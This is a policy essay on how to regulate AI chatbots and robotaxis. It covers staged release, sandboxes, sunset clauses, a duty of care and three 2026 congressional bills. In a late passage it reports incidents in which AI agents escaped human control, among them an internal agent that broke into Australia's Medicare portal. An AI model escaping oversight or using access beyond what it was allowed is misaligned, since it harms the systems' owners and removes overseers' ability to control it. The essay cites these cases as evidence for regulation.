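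The approval process still misses many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new warning of the most serious kind or named in an FDA safety announcement. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the products were withdrawn, so in most cases doctors could still prescribe the medicine with the new safety information. These figures are a good argument for monitoring drugs after approval. They are a poor reason to abolish the trials required beforehand, because a study of approved drugs leaves out the dangerous ones that trials stopped.

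Eight years of trials would make no sense for a chatbot that its maker changes several times a year. A regulator could instead approve each major version after a shorter test for known faults, such as encouragement of self-harm. The test could stop a company from releasing a version that was plainly worse than the last, but it would not reveal dependence or other harms that develop slowly.

Such a system needs enough testers, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out in discussing a proposed check by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. If five companies each released a model every two months and one team needed six weeks per model, CAISI would need at least four teams (30 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 3.5). With fewer, the queue would grow or the tests would get shorter. The institute adds that, with only about five leading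 developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

### Between approval and waiting

Staged release limits how many people an unknown fault can affect. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, a release to a billion people harms about 2,500 in the first three months. A release to ten million harms about 25, which may be enough to reveal the problem if the company is looking for it.

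In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four steps over nine months because it feared misuse. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time, so nobody can tell whether the caution helped. The benefit of California's robotaxi permits is easier to see. Companies must get separate permission to test with a driver, to test without one and to offer driverless rides to the public. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, when the company had hundreds of cars on the road rather than many thousands.

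Governments can also supervise a trial directly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test a system under controlled conditions before they offer it more widely. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This is evidence of a benefit to the firms, but it doesn't measure their customers' safety. Trials of chatbots are feasible. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults and had staff monitor the conversations. Symptoms of depression fell more among its users than in a group waiting for access. But only about half of the participants used the chatbot at first. Even if none of them had been harmed, the risk of harm could still be almost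 3%, by the rule of three.

Legislators who are unsure about a rule can give it an end date, though politics often seems to decide whether such rules end. Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, kept extending the ban, and made it permanent in 2016. It let its ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004. An end date works better if somebody must examine the evidence before that date arrives. NHTSA's crash-reporting order comes close to this. The White House can approve such a demand for information for no more than three years at a time, so the agency has to justify the burden again and invite comments.

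In 2020, before Congress had given it explicit authority to do so, the FDA approved a plan for future changes to Caption Guidance, an AI medical device that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Approving changes in advance removes a reason to postpone useful updates, but there is little public evidence on whether medical devices with such plans are safer. A chatbot regulator could use the same method for routine changes. It would have to exclude changes to what the company optimises for, since those can alter the chatbot's behaviour in ways that nobody foresaw when the plan was written.

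Lawmakers can impose a general duty of care without predicting which faults will appear. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. In the year it passed, 651 employees died in accidents at work, compared with 124 workers in 2024–25. Much of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry, and inspectors and detailed regulations also helped, so the general duty explains only part of it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

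### The three federal proposals

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much a company would have to do before release.

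Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent evaluators but sets no binding federal safety standards. Targeted News Service reported that her office published a summary of the revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The July version required the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made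 a fresh finding. This would let the government act on incomplete evidence but require it to review the decision soon afterward.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office.

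SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days to write its main rules. If Congress had passed both on 1 March 2027, FRONTIER's main rules would have been due by the end of August 2027, and SAFE's delayed measures would have started in September 2028. Officials could easily be late, as NHTSA has been with many rules Congress ordered. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for MONITOR's approval system, which could not work until the evaluators were ready.

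These proposals mainly address harms other than those caused by companion chatbots and robotaxis. The July version of FRONTIER defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suicides that a chatbot contributed to would not meet that definition, even if there were 500, because each would be a separate incident. The duty to publish a safety framework applied only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, which would exclude most makers of companion apps.

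### Gradual adoption or a race against the technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that better models change society only after people have used them to build useful products and organisations have rearranged their work around those products, a process that takes decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous are especially careful about adopting new systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour existing regulators, better evidence and measures that help society recover from harm, rather than drastic limits on who may build powerful models. In a follow-up that September, they emphasised that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

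This view fits robotaxis well, because they have spread city by city and California could restrict Waymo's cars with powers it already had. It fits consumer chatbots badly, because a teenager can download a companion app in a minute without asking anyone, while a hospital may spend years deciding whether to adopt a system. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users before any state had a law on companion chatbots.

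Others think AI is developing too fast to wait for injuries before making rules. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. Three days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They cited a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human control. The White House had dismissed the security risks of AI for months, but its position began to change after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*.

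The incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, so they support early rules against harm too large for a court to compensate. They provide less evidence about products on sale. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system, so a check before public release would not have stopped it, though SAFE's tests before internal use might have.

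A fixed set of detailed rules could still become outdated. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers, argues that "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers evaluators who are accountable for real-world results. That would help only if the evaluators did not depend on the goodwill of the companies that hire them. FRONTIER's July version would have required the Government Accountability Office to report on the evaluators' independence every year.

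The two camps agree on some policies despite their different forecasts. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect very rapid progress. They all supported more transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies. For chatbots, a legislature could begin by requiring companies to report regularly on signs of distress and dependence among users. This requirement would be easy to change if it proved useless, and the reports would provide evidence for stricter rules if the harm turned out to be serious.
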